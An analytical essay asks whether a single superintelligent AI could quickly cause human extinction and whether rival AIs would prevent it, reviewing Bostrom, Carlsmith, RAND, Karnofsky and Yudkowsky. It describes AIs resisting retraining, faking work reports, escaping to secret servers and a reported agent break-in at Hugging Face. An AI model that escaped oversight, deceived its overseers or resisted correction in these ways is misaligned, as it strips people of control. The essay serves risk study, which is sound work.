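# Could one superintelligent AI quickly kill everyone, and would many comparable AIs make it harder?

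## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for some two decades over whether a sufficiently capable AI system could cause human extinction. In the best-known scenario, a single AI far more capable than any person or institution pursues a goal that human survival does not serve, and it kills everyone before anyone can organise a response. In another, several such systems exist, with different developers or different goals, and none is clearly stronger than the rest. Some of them would lose something if humanity died out, perhaps a workforce, a trading partner or people whose welfare they value. The presence of rivals could make humans safer, because one system could block another's attack. But it could also give an attacker a reason to hurry, and AI systems that settled their differences peacefully might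 leave humans out of the settlement.

### Takeover, extinction and rapid extinction

People debating AI catastrophe often conflate three events that have different requirements, so a sound argument for one can fail to establish the others. In a takeover, humans permanently lose the ability to decide their future, whether or not anyone kills them. Extinction means that no humans survive, or too few to recover. Rapid extinction is extinction within days to months of the first open hostile act, with no earlier period of AI rule.

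Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave one of the most careful arguments that AI could take over. He supposes that by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. He also supposes that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. Finally, he supposes that some of the latter will be deployed and seek power, that together they will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability of all this at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. No step requires mass death. They could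 all hold in a world where AI systems ran every army and factory and eight billion people lived on in comfort with no say in anything.

An AI takeover would lead to extinction only if the AIs in charge then killed people or let them die. Ryan Greenblatt examines this step in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He guesses that if misaligned AIs (systems that go badly against their developers' intentions) seized effectively all power, the expected death toll would be about half of the people then living, and the probability of literal extinction would be around 25%. He puts extinction well short of certainty because an AI that already rules would give up little by sparing humans. He thinks sparing them would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that AIs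 could eventually reach, so even a slight motive to keep people alive might be enough. He warns that these are low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, though the way he divides them up is useful.

That division also distinguishes rapid extinction from extinction in general. Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. The largest share of his 25%, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion. In that scenario, AIs already in control build on such a scale that they boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for energy and material, and humans die as a by-product. He gives only about 5% to extinction through the takeover itself, where killing everyone helps an AI gain or keep power, and that figure applies to worlds in which industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. The industrial argument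 therefore gives no reason to expect an attack that kills everyone within weeks.

John Clark Levin disputes that people would die passively while factories spread. He argues that humans would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an AI that planned such an expansion would have to deal with human resistance early, and the slow route to extinction would begin to resemble the fast one. That would change how likely each route is, but they would still be separate events.

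Extinction would end human control, but an AI that could kill everyone would not necessarily end up in control of anything. Suppose a system had access to a weapon that could kill all humans, but ran in data centres that human technicians kept powered and repaired. It could destroy humanity and then stop working a few weeks later. An argument that such a system could kill everyone would support the possibility of rapid extinction, but not of a lasting AI government.

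### Superintelligence and decisive power

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* used that word for any intellect far better than humans at virtually every kind of mental work. A superintelligent agent is an AI system that fits this description and also pursues goals. It acts on the world to achieve them, guided by a model of how the world works. A system that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense, however good its answers are.

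Nobody has shown that such an agent exists, but the strongest systems of 2026 can do a good deal without permission. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. This falls far short of overpowering the world's governments or killing everyone, and no one has demonstrated a system that can do either.

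Bostrom calls the lead that would matter most a decisive strategic advantage. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, reports that he means superiority, in technology and otherwise, large enough to permit complete world domination. Takahashi proposes a more exact test: an agent has the advantage when it has an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. The advantage depends on the surroundings. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might be insufficient today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may have to withstand every attack that others can mount now or later. An agent might therefore become able to kill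 everyone well before it could rule, though if it had comparable rivals, it would still have to deal with their response.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that its holder might or might not use. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a world order that could follow if the holder did use it. A singleton is an order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be a singleton. A singleton may also contain an enormous number of independent agents who pursue their own ends, much as the citizens of a liberal state do.

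A world is unipolar when one agent holds the decisive power, and multipolar when several comparable agents hold it. Agents are comparable when they are close enough in capability that none can be sure of defeating the others. It is unclear how large a difference this allows. Takahashi argues that a slight lead in predicting opponents gives little advantage, because the computing needed for many prediction problems grows steeply with the size of the problem. If each additional variable doubles the work, an agent with twice its rival's computing power can handle only one more variable. Extra computing power helps more where the work grows more slowly, so the argument is strongest for the hardest problems. On this reasoning, agents could differ a fair amount in computing power and still be comparable.

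A multipolar world may not stay multipolar. Takahashi describes one in which treaties, or the agents' effects on each other, keep any agent from gaining a decisive advantage, but he does not rule out a singleton emerging later. A chance windfall of resources could give one agent a temporary lead, which it might make permanent before the others caught up.

### Why an AI might attack without hatred

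The argument that most researchers take seriously does not depend on an AI having the grudge or lust for power common in fiction. It rests on two claims from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning anything an agent might want for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which an agent can apply to counting grains of sand as well as to curing disease. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also thinks the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral truths, since an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them or be moved by them. The thesis leaves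 open which goals real AI systems are likely to have.

His instrumental convergence thesis connects these arbitrary goals to human safety. Some aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt them as instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued for the sake of something else. Bostrom lists survival, the protection of one's current goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Suppose an AI's only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would let it calculate more digits, but they need matter and energy that people are using for other purposes. People might also switch the AI off. Humans therefore matter to it as a possible threat and as a supply of physical resources, even if it has no feelings about them. It cooperates with them while that yields the most digits, but has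 a reason to attack once it expects more digits from a world without them. Its earlier good behaviour would have given no warning.

Modest goals do not necessarily remove the problem. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as doing so did not sacrifice anything it cared about. Such an agent is more dangerous than an ordinary accident because it would work against attempts to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

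This argument is an incomplete case for rapid extinction. It explains why an AI might take resources and remove threats, but killing everyone is only one way to do that. An agent would also need to judge a sudden attack better than trading with humans, ruling them, or waiting. Bostrom's reasoning is also clearest for an agent with no serious rivals. He notes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for agents competing with others of similar power, and that strategic considerations complicate their instrumental reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. The basic argument is therefore weakest when several comparable agents exist.

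### One agent or many

Counting companies, products or machines can give the wrong number of AI agents. Software can move between machines and copy itself exactly. Bostrom adds that advanced software agents might swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own personalities, which would make bodies and personalities poor guides to where one agent ends and another begins. He suggests that for some purposes it makes more sense to distinguish such agents by their final goals.

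Many copies of one model, in data centres on several continents, may therefore act as a single agent if they all want the same outcome. Destroying one copy slightly reduces their combined capacity, but the others can still pursue that outcome. But two versions of one company's product may be rivals if training has left them with different goals. The older version would have a particular reason for conflict, because an agent that wants to achieve its present goals has reason to resist a successor or retraining that would replace those goals.

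To share a goal, the copies must want the same state of the world. If every copy wants humanity to flourish, or wants the universe full of paperclips, they are on the same side. If every copy wants its own survival above all, their goals conflict even though they are worded the same, as when two people both want the only seat in a lifeboat. Copies that share a goal also need a way to coordinate. In the Hugging Face incident, roughly 500 of the agents stayed out of the attack, which may reflect their circumstances more than any difference in their goals.

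Agents that start out separate can also effectively merge. Bostrom observes that if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to share fundamentally the same values, they would count as one agency and form a singleton. Advanced agents might get part of the way by agreement. An agent that can change its own goals, and let others verify the change, could make keeping its promises a final goal so that others can trust it. Ten separately built superintelligent systems might then act toward humans as a single system would. A takeover also doesn't need a single winner, since Carlsmith's argument includes cases where many power-seeking systems together disempower humanity and none dominates the others.

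### The parts of the problem

To kill everyone quickly, one AI has to be capable of killing even the last communities that could rebuild a population. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, judged this very hard but could not rule it out. The AI also has to gain the power to carry out such an attack before anyone stops it, starting from whatever position its developers gave it. Unless it doesn't care whether it survives, it has to be self-sufficient, meaning able to keep its power, chips and machines running without people. If comparable agents exist, it also has to keep them from stopping it. Such agents might well exist, because today's leading developers are close to each other in capability. Each agent's goals matter throughout, because the attacker's goals determine whether an attack is worth making, and its rivals' goals determine whether any of them would accept losses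 to prevent it.

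## How hard it is to kill every human

An attack could kill almost everyone and still fall well short of extinction. About 8.2 billion people live on Earth, so a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of them would leave some 820,000, roughly the population of San Francisco. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If recovery takes about 5,000 people, an attacker would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to prevent it.

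| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99994% | about 4,900 |

The worst losses on record fall near the top of this table. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed overview of the research, cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. A catastrophe that killed the same share of the world's population would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century.

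The figure of 5,000 is only a rough guide. Five thousand people in one fertile valley would have a fair chance of recovering, but the same number split into five hundred isolated groups of ten might not. Groups too small to recover could also live on for decades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction in the strict biological sense as no living humans remaining, so a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. Under the broader definition, which includes leaving too few people to recover, an attacker could succeed long before the last person died.

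The collapse of civilisation would not be enough on either definition. People lived without power grids, banks or governments for most of our species' history, and some communities still depend on them very little.

### Why the last survivors are the hardest to reach

The table makes the last steps look easier than they would be, because the survivors of a first attack would not be a random sample. Many would be alive because they lived on remote islands, worked at polar stations, or belonged to communities that grew their own food and saw few outsiders. Whatever protected them the first time would probably protect many of them again. Repeating an attack that had killed 99.99% of humanity would therefore probably leave more of the 820,000 survivors alive than the 82 expected if survival were pure luck.

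Suppose that one person in a thousand lives in such a place, which makes 8.2 million people. An attack kills half of this isolated group and everybody else. Its overall death rate is 99.95%, yet 4.1 million people survive. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, it would have to kill about 99.94% of the isolated group. Making the attack deadlier in cities would not reduce the number of survivors, because everyone there is already dead. These numbers are invented, but whenever some people are much harder to reach than others, an attack can have a very high overall death rate and still leave many survivors.

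Communities that heard of a worldwide catastrophe would also react, and could close their borders, move or change what they ate. ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore argues that extinction requires that the catastrophe eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit, that anyone left be unable to survive or reproduce, and that people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it fall short. An isolated settlement that depends on imported fuel or medicine may not last long, but an attacker cannot count on every settlement depending on imports.

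Research on other threats suggests that humans are hard to wipe out. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on how long the human genus has survived, that the yearly chance of extinction from causes unrelated to human activity is below one in 870,000. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. He finds that many of the threats people worry about could cause a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to cause human extinction alone, and that extinction is "a very high bar" even for several combined.

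The human survival record is weaker evidence about a superintelligent attacker than it may appear, because it comes from hazards with no intent to kill. Unlike an asteroid or a natural epidemic, a superintelligent agent could search for the people it missed, change its approach when a village isolated itself, and choose its methods with survivors in mind. To judge how humans would fare against a deliberate attempt, we have to examine what such an attempt would involve.

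### The RAND study

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is the most direct attempt to assess how hard it would be for an AI to kill every human. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They supposed that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out in detail how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the planet. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of society as extinction.

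Three unconvincing scenarios would not prove the hypothesis, because a fourth might be convincing, and one convincing scenario is enough to refute it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that might well kill everyone doesn't count if nobody can be sure that it would.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the world's nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, and people are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. He expects some people would survive and could rebuild the species.

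The RAND team's argument about survivors holds even if an AI fires every nuclear warhead. The team thought that strict safeguards currently prevent an AI from causing a launch. According to the Los Angeles Times article *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), they expected this could change if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions or an AI gained unauthorised access.

Researchers disagree about how many people a nuclear war would kill. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, mostly because smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. Another team predicts much less smoke and milder effects. Even in the first model, about three billion people survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers direct extinction unlikely. In October 2026, a Lancet commission of several dozen experts concluded that nuclear conflict and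 the misuse of AI both have "extinction potential" this century, according to Common Dreams in *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. An accompanying Lancet editorial described the likelihood of both as low. The commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, which are evidence that a war could start. Its argument that famine would affect every region, including those far from the fighting, is more relevant to extinction, but a famine could do that without killing everyone in any region.

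The RAND team was less sure about disease. They could not determine whether an AI-directed pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out. Vermeer calls it a plausible threat, which is consistent with the report's finding but sounds more alarming. The team did not expect lethality to be the main obstacle, and instead stressed the difficulty of reaching communities that would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. An AI would have to infect these communities or kill them another way, when the workers who kept its own machines running might be dead.

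Experts who weren't considering a superintelligent attacker disagree widely about how likely engineered disease is to cause human extinction. Two researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites judged the chance of extinction mainly from this cause to be extremely low, but did not rule it out. The philosopher Toby Ord put it as high as one in 30 over the coming century, a figure the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised as too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction would be most plausible if disease acted together with other factors.

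Deliberately heating the planet came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis. Vermeer argues that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes the report's description of this as "a true extinction threat". That phrase refers to what people could do without AI, and the same report calls it "unclear" how AI might help. An attacker would need to produce the gases on an enormous scale, and hide the purpose and effects of doing so for long enough that nobody stopped it.

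An attacker could also combine these methods. If one killed most people and another targeted the survivors, neither would have to kill as many people as it would alone. The RAND team raised this possibility and added that even a surviving population large enough to recover might die out, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. The three separate assessments therefore understate what a capable attacker might do. But an attacker combining methods would have more to prepare and conceal, and the people who survived one method might also be hard to reach with the other.

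### Four things an AI would need

The RAND team drew four requirements from the three scenarios. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction. It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories. It would have to persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to avoid detection. And it would have to keep working without people to maintain it, because killing the survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these.

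If he is right, reliably denying an AI any one of the four requirements would be enough to stop it from killing everyone. But the requirements are less separate than the list makes them seem, and two of them assume a particular kind of attack.

An AI might try to kill everyone to remove a threat, even if it didn't value extinction for its own sake. Humans could also die as a by-product of industrial expansion, without the AI aiming to kill them. The RAND team found that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, which is plausible for the scenarios they studied but doesn't rule out unintended extinction by other routes.

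Persuasion and physical control can partly replace each other. An AI with few machines would need many human helpers, while one that already commanded capable robots would need fewer. Even then, it would have to avoid detection until it was ready. The need to operate without people rests on RAND's assumption that the opening attack would leave survivors for the AI to pursue. If that attack killed everyone, an AI that didn't care about its own future would have succeeded even if it shut down immediately afterwards. RAND's assumption is reasonable for the known methods, which do not seem capable of killing everyone in an opening attack.

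The chance that a future AI meets all four requirements depends on how closely they are linked, and it need not be small. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of meeting each one. If the four chances are independent, it has about a 6% chance of meeting them all. If the requirements were always met together, the chance would be 50%. Skill at planning and engineering would help with several of them, so an AI that meets one is more likely to meet the others. Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four, perhaps without intending to. That AI might still fail to kill everyone, since meeting the requirements would only put it in a position to try.

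### Means that nobody has described

The most serious objection to the RAND study is that it gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods that people already know. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, raised this objection in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). In its view, the researchers had tried to predict the choices of something far more intelligent than themselves, which is a poor basis for confidence.

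In 1900, a careful panel could have listed every known way to destroy a city and left out nuclear weapons, because nobody had discovered the physics behind them. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies nobody has yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. If a superintelligent agent could do decades of research in a short time, it might develop some of them while humans still had only their present defences.

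One reader who commented on the Observatory's reply thought this proved too little. The reader conceded that nobody can reason as a superhuman mind would, but argued that a hostile AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that a critic of RAND should start with an example that works. People who believe in the danger have had trouble giving one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", the Los Angeles Times reported. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, dismissed the extinction arguments as science fiction.

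RAND's critics are right that a study of three methods cannot rule out a fourth. The lack of a public example of another method is also weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in most fields, because anyone who had a workable plan would have good reason not to publish it. But no one can calculate how many people an unspecified weapon would kill, or say what would stop it. Anyone who claims that a superintelligent agent would certainly find such a weapon is relying on a general belief about what intelligence can achieve, and needs to defend that belief.

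The survivor arithmetic also applies to an unknown weapon. It would have to reach people on every inhabited continent and on remote islands, including those who were indoors, underground or at sea. It would have to work before they adapted, or keep working afterwards. It would also be subject to physical limits on energy, materials and transport. Greater intelligence might use these resources more efficiently but could not remove the limits. A new technology might meet these conditions more easily than the three that RAND studied, for instance if it could spread by itself and detect which places it had missed. Whether anything could do this quickly enough is an open scientific question, and RAND's results do not settle it.

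### What forecasters believe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month contest in which 169 people estimated the risk of human extinction. Some were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded both accuracy and reasoning that helped others improve their forecasts. The contest counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

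The forecasters also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 12% among the experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. The experts' median for human extinction from AI was a quarter of their figure for this catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was between a fifth and a sixth of theirs. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but these suggest that even people who took AI catastrophe seriously expected most such catastrophes to leave survivors.

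These forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, and the forecasters had seen nothing like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. No one had tested whether people who forecast well on questions that resolve within a few years also forecast well on questions about 2100.

Other estimates are higher, partly because they cover more than extinction. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". Some of them may have had in mind a future in which humans survive but never regain control. Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that people who estimate the probability of "doom" do not all mean the same event, and that no scientific method exists for finding the odds. ÓhÉigeartaigh says this is because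 some of these events are extremely rare, others have never happened, and many would involve several causes acting together. The estimates are therefore informed opinions that add little evidence about whether any particular attack would work.

### How quickly it could happen

Most of this research is about whether extinction is possible at all. The RAND team considered slow routes as well as fast ones, and the forecasters considered extinction at any time up to 2100. Killing everyone within days to months would be much harder.

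Deliberate heating, the scenario that RAND found most threatening in principle, is the worst fit for a quick extinction. An attacker might spend a long time preparing in secret, and the planet would then take years or longer to become uninhabitable. A nuclear war could kill huge numbers of people within hours, but in the worst models most of the deaths come from hunger over the following years, and some people would probably survive. We might learn something from both scenarios about how humans could go extinct, but they give little support to the idea that everyone would die within weeks.

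Disease could act faster, which makes RAND's uncertainty about it more important. But the isolated communities that the team worried about would also take the longest to reach. Suppose an attack has already killed 99.99% of humanity, and the 820,000 survivors live in 8,200 groups of 100. To bring the total below 5,000, the attacker can leave no more than 49 groups alive. To finish within 90 days, it would have to find and destroy about 90 groups a day across the whole Earth. If the survivors lived in groups of 20, it would have to destroy about 450 a day.

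A superintelligent agent with satellites and a large force of autonomous machines might be able to kill everyone quickly. One with only software and a few hired helpers almost certainly could not. It could instead take control and kill the survivors later, and the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI in control would have no need to hurry. Extinction would then be easier to achieve, but it would not be rapid. To kill everyone within months, the agent would need either a weapon that missed almost nobody, which no one has yet described, or command of enough machines to hunt down the survivors. It would have to acquire most of those machines before anyone realised it was hostile.

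## How one superintelligent agent could gain the power to do it, and how fast

A superintelligent agent would probably begin as software on its developer's computers, with no weapons, factories or soldiers. Writers who think it could still defeat humanity disagree about how. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that it could invent a technology that kills everyone at once. Holden Karnofsky thinks that even AIs no smarter than people could win, because there could be so many of them. The Existential Risk Observatory expects an AI to take control first, after which it could kill people at any time, or never do so. Of these arguments, only Yudkowsky's leads directly to rapid extinction.

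### A sudden strike

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on AI risk. In a 2022 list of arguments, he wrote that if humanity lost a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI, everyone on Earth could drop dead within the same second. In his example, the AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, and gets people to carry out the first physical steps without knowing what they are helping with. The machines spread unnoticed until they have reached everyone, and then they all act at the same time.

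A strike of this kind would avoid leaving isolated survivors. A remote community can close its borders when it hears of a catastrophe, but it has no reason to while nothing seems wrong. The preparation might take years, but the extinction would still be rapid, because almost no time would pass between the first open hostile act and the last death.

Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a very capable AI could do, so a flaw in his example would not show that humans were safe. But a lower bound has to be achievable, and this one rests on several assumptions. The machines must be physically possible and must work and multiply in every climate where people live. The agent must design them with little trial and error. Its human helpers must not realise what they are making, and nobody else can discover the machines while they spread. Yudkowsky points to existing analyses of what such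 machines could physically do, but nobody has built one.

He returned to the subject in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the institute's president. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that they compare a war against superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They argue that machines could think thousands of times faster than people, copy themselves in minutes and find strategies based on science humans have not discovered. The cavalry would certainly lose, because two centuries of industry have supplied the modern army's weapons. A new superintelligence, however, would have to close that industrial gap from inside a data centre. Kraus doubts that it could easily invent self-copying factories, especially if it were only moderately better than humans.

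### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tries to make the argument without assuming superintelligence or unknown technology. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that a company builds an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the company can run a great many copies on the same hardware.

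His figures come from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10^30 basic arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time for one copy.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. Hardware that completed the training in a year could then run about 300 million copies continuously. Hardware that completed it in three months would have to be four times as powerful, and could run well over a billion. Karnofsky uses the lower figure and compares it with a world working-age population of about five billion. This comparison understates the copies' labor, because a copy running continuously would work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

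Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Raising that figure tenfold and changing nothing else would cut his estimate to about 30 million copies. He notes, however, that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give more copies than he estimates, because training would also take more computing power. Once running, the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it.

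Even a billion AIs would be vulnerable if people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would need a headquarters, a property where they could run safely and build equipment. They might persuade or pay people to rent it for them, so that it looked like an ordinary business. Or they might stay on a company's servers and fake the evidence that they were doing their assigned work. He expects some warning signs, but thinks the AIs, like a population on the verge of revolt, would mostly avoid doomed attacks until they saw a chance to win together. He thinks keeping the number of AIs small might not help much, because a single escaped AI could rent or steal the computing power that everyone else had left unused.

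This is a strong argument that human-level AIs could become a serious military opponent. It depends heavily on the copies acting together, which Karnofsky assumes from the start. He also uses "defeat" to cover killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, so his argument is mainly about takeover. Extra copies also help less with some kinds of work than others. A billion researchers can test many ideas at once, but if the next step depends on a month-long experiment, they all have to wait for it.

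### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that its researchers had asked the wrong question. They had estimated how hard it would be to kill every human with one kind of attack, but people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and after which the country surrendered. At the same ratio, conquering today's world would take about a million deaths, compared with more than eight billion for extinction.

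The Observatory thinks an AI might not need even this much violence. It might manipulate news and social media until people no longer wanted to resist, or rob banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire helpers. The Observatory also finds support in RAND's own report, which took seriously the risk that an AI might bring about nuclear war by deceiving officials who can authorise a launch or by gaining control of the weapons itself. RAND did not consider either an extinction threat, because some people would survive a nuclear winter. The Observatory argues that an AI could take control without killing the survivors, and could then bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. It concedes that all this is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it.

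The Dutch surrender is good evidence that a population can give in after only a small share of it has died, but weaker evidence that an AI could obtain a surrender. Germany had already invaded with a large army and could bomb more cities, so the Dutch could see what would happen if they kept fighting. They also had some reason to expect that most of them would live. People who suspected an AI of planning to kill everyone would be much harder to persuade, since they would have nothing to gain by surrendering. The surrender also did not end all resistance. The Dutch government had escaped to London and stayed in the war, and other countries' armies eventually drove the occupiers out. An AI that had conquered the whole world would face no outside armies, but it would first have to subdue every country that could supply one.

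The surrendered population was also useful to Germany, which wanted Dutch workers, farms and factories, and most of the people who surrendered were still alive when the war ended. However, the occupation also supports the Observatory's point that control can make mass killing far easier than it would have been in open war. Over the following years, the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and the civil administration they had taken over helped find the victims. Even so, the killing took years, and the killers had human collaborators. The example therefore supports the possibility of takeover, and perhaps of extinction some time afterwards, but it does not show that an AI could or would kill everyone within months.

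How much an AI would gain from killing people depends partly on how strong it is. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of the population because it would have more trouble securing victory any other way. An AI that had won only partial control might also kill people who still threatened it, though sparing people could help it keep human allies during the transition. His reasoning complicates the case for rapid extinction, because the AIs that most need to kill to win are also the least able to kill everyone. An AI strong enough to reach every settlement could probably win without killing everyone, so it would need some other reason to kill quickly.

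Yudkowsky and Soares's extended example is closer to this route than to the 2022 strike scenario. In Scott Alexander's summary, from his Astral Codex Ten review of their book, an AI called Sable slips instructions into a weaker version of itself that its developer is about to release. It then steals a copy of itself, gathers money and helpers, and runs in secret. It doesn't kill everyone yet because its data centres still need human maintenance. Instead it releases a disease that later makes many people seriously ill, and humanity gives it enormous computing power to search for cures and puts AI to work across the economy. Sable puts off becoming fully superintelligent until it has enough computing power to work out how to keep its goals intact as it improves itself. Once it is superintelligent, it can use either automated factories and robots or nanotechnology it invents to manage without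 people. It then kills them, or expands its industry until they die as a side effect.

In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They think Sable's developer might simply have told it to improve itself as much as possible, in which case the story could have skipped its middle. This defends the possibility of a fast takeover, but the story can't be evidence for one. Alexander thinks the story also doesn't do enough to justify having a single dangerous AI. Sable becomes far more capable when it runs on many chips at once, through a technique invented for the story, and he sees this as an extra assumption that replaces gradual progress by many competing AIs with one sudden jump. Kraus objects that every obstacle Sable overcomes is also a place where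 better security or monitoring might have stopped it.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that an AI uses up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipes out humanity in the process. This is much closer to Greenblatt's industrial expansion than to a surprise attack, which even they do not present as the main reason to expect extinction. However, they consider such an expansion far more likely to kill everyone than Greenblatt does.

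### How fast physical work could go

A fast thinker still has to wait for events in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, where they imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

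The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose human scientists would take ten years to develop a weapon, spending eight of them thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than they do would finish the eight years of thinking in about three days. If it needs the same experiments, in the same order, the project still takes two years. An AI that thinks a million times faster than the scientists would save only about three more days.

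The main question is whether the AI would need the same experiments as human scientists. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that better reasoning can often replace them. A good enough AI scientist might find the answer in existing data or devise a quicker test. It might run many tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. If it was still unsure, it could build a device that would work whichever theory was true. They also point out that people improve their equipment as they go. The Human Genome Project was expected to last 15 years but finished two years early, and its scientists used better methods to map most of the genome in the final two years.

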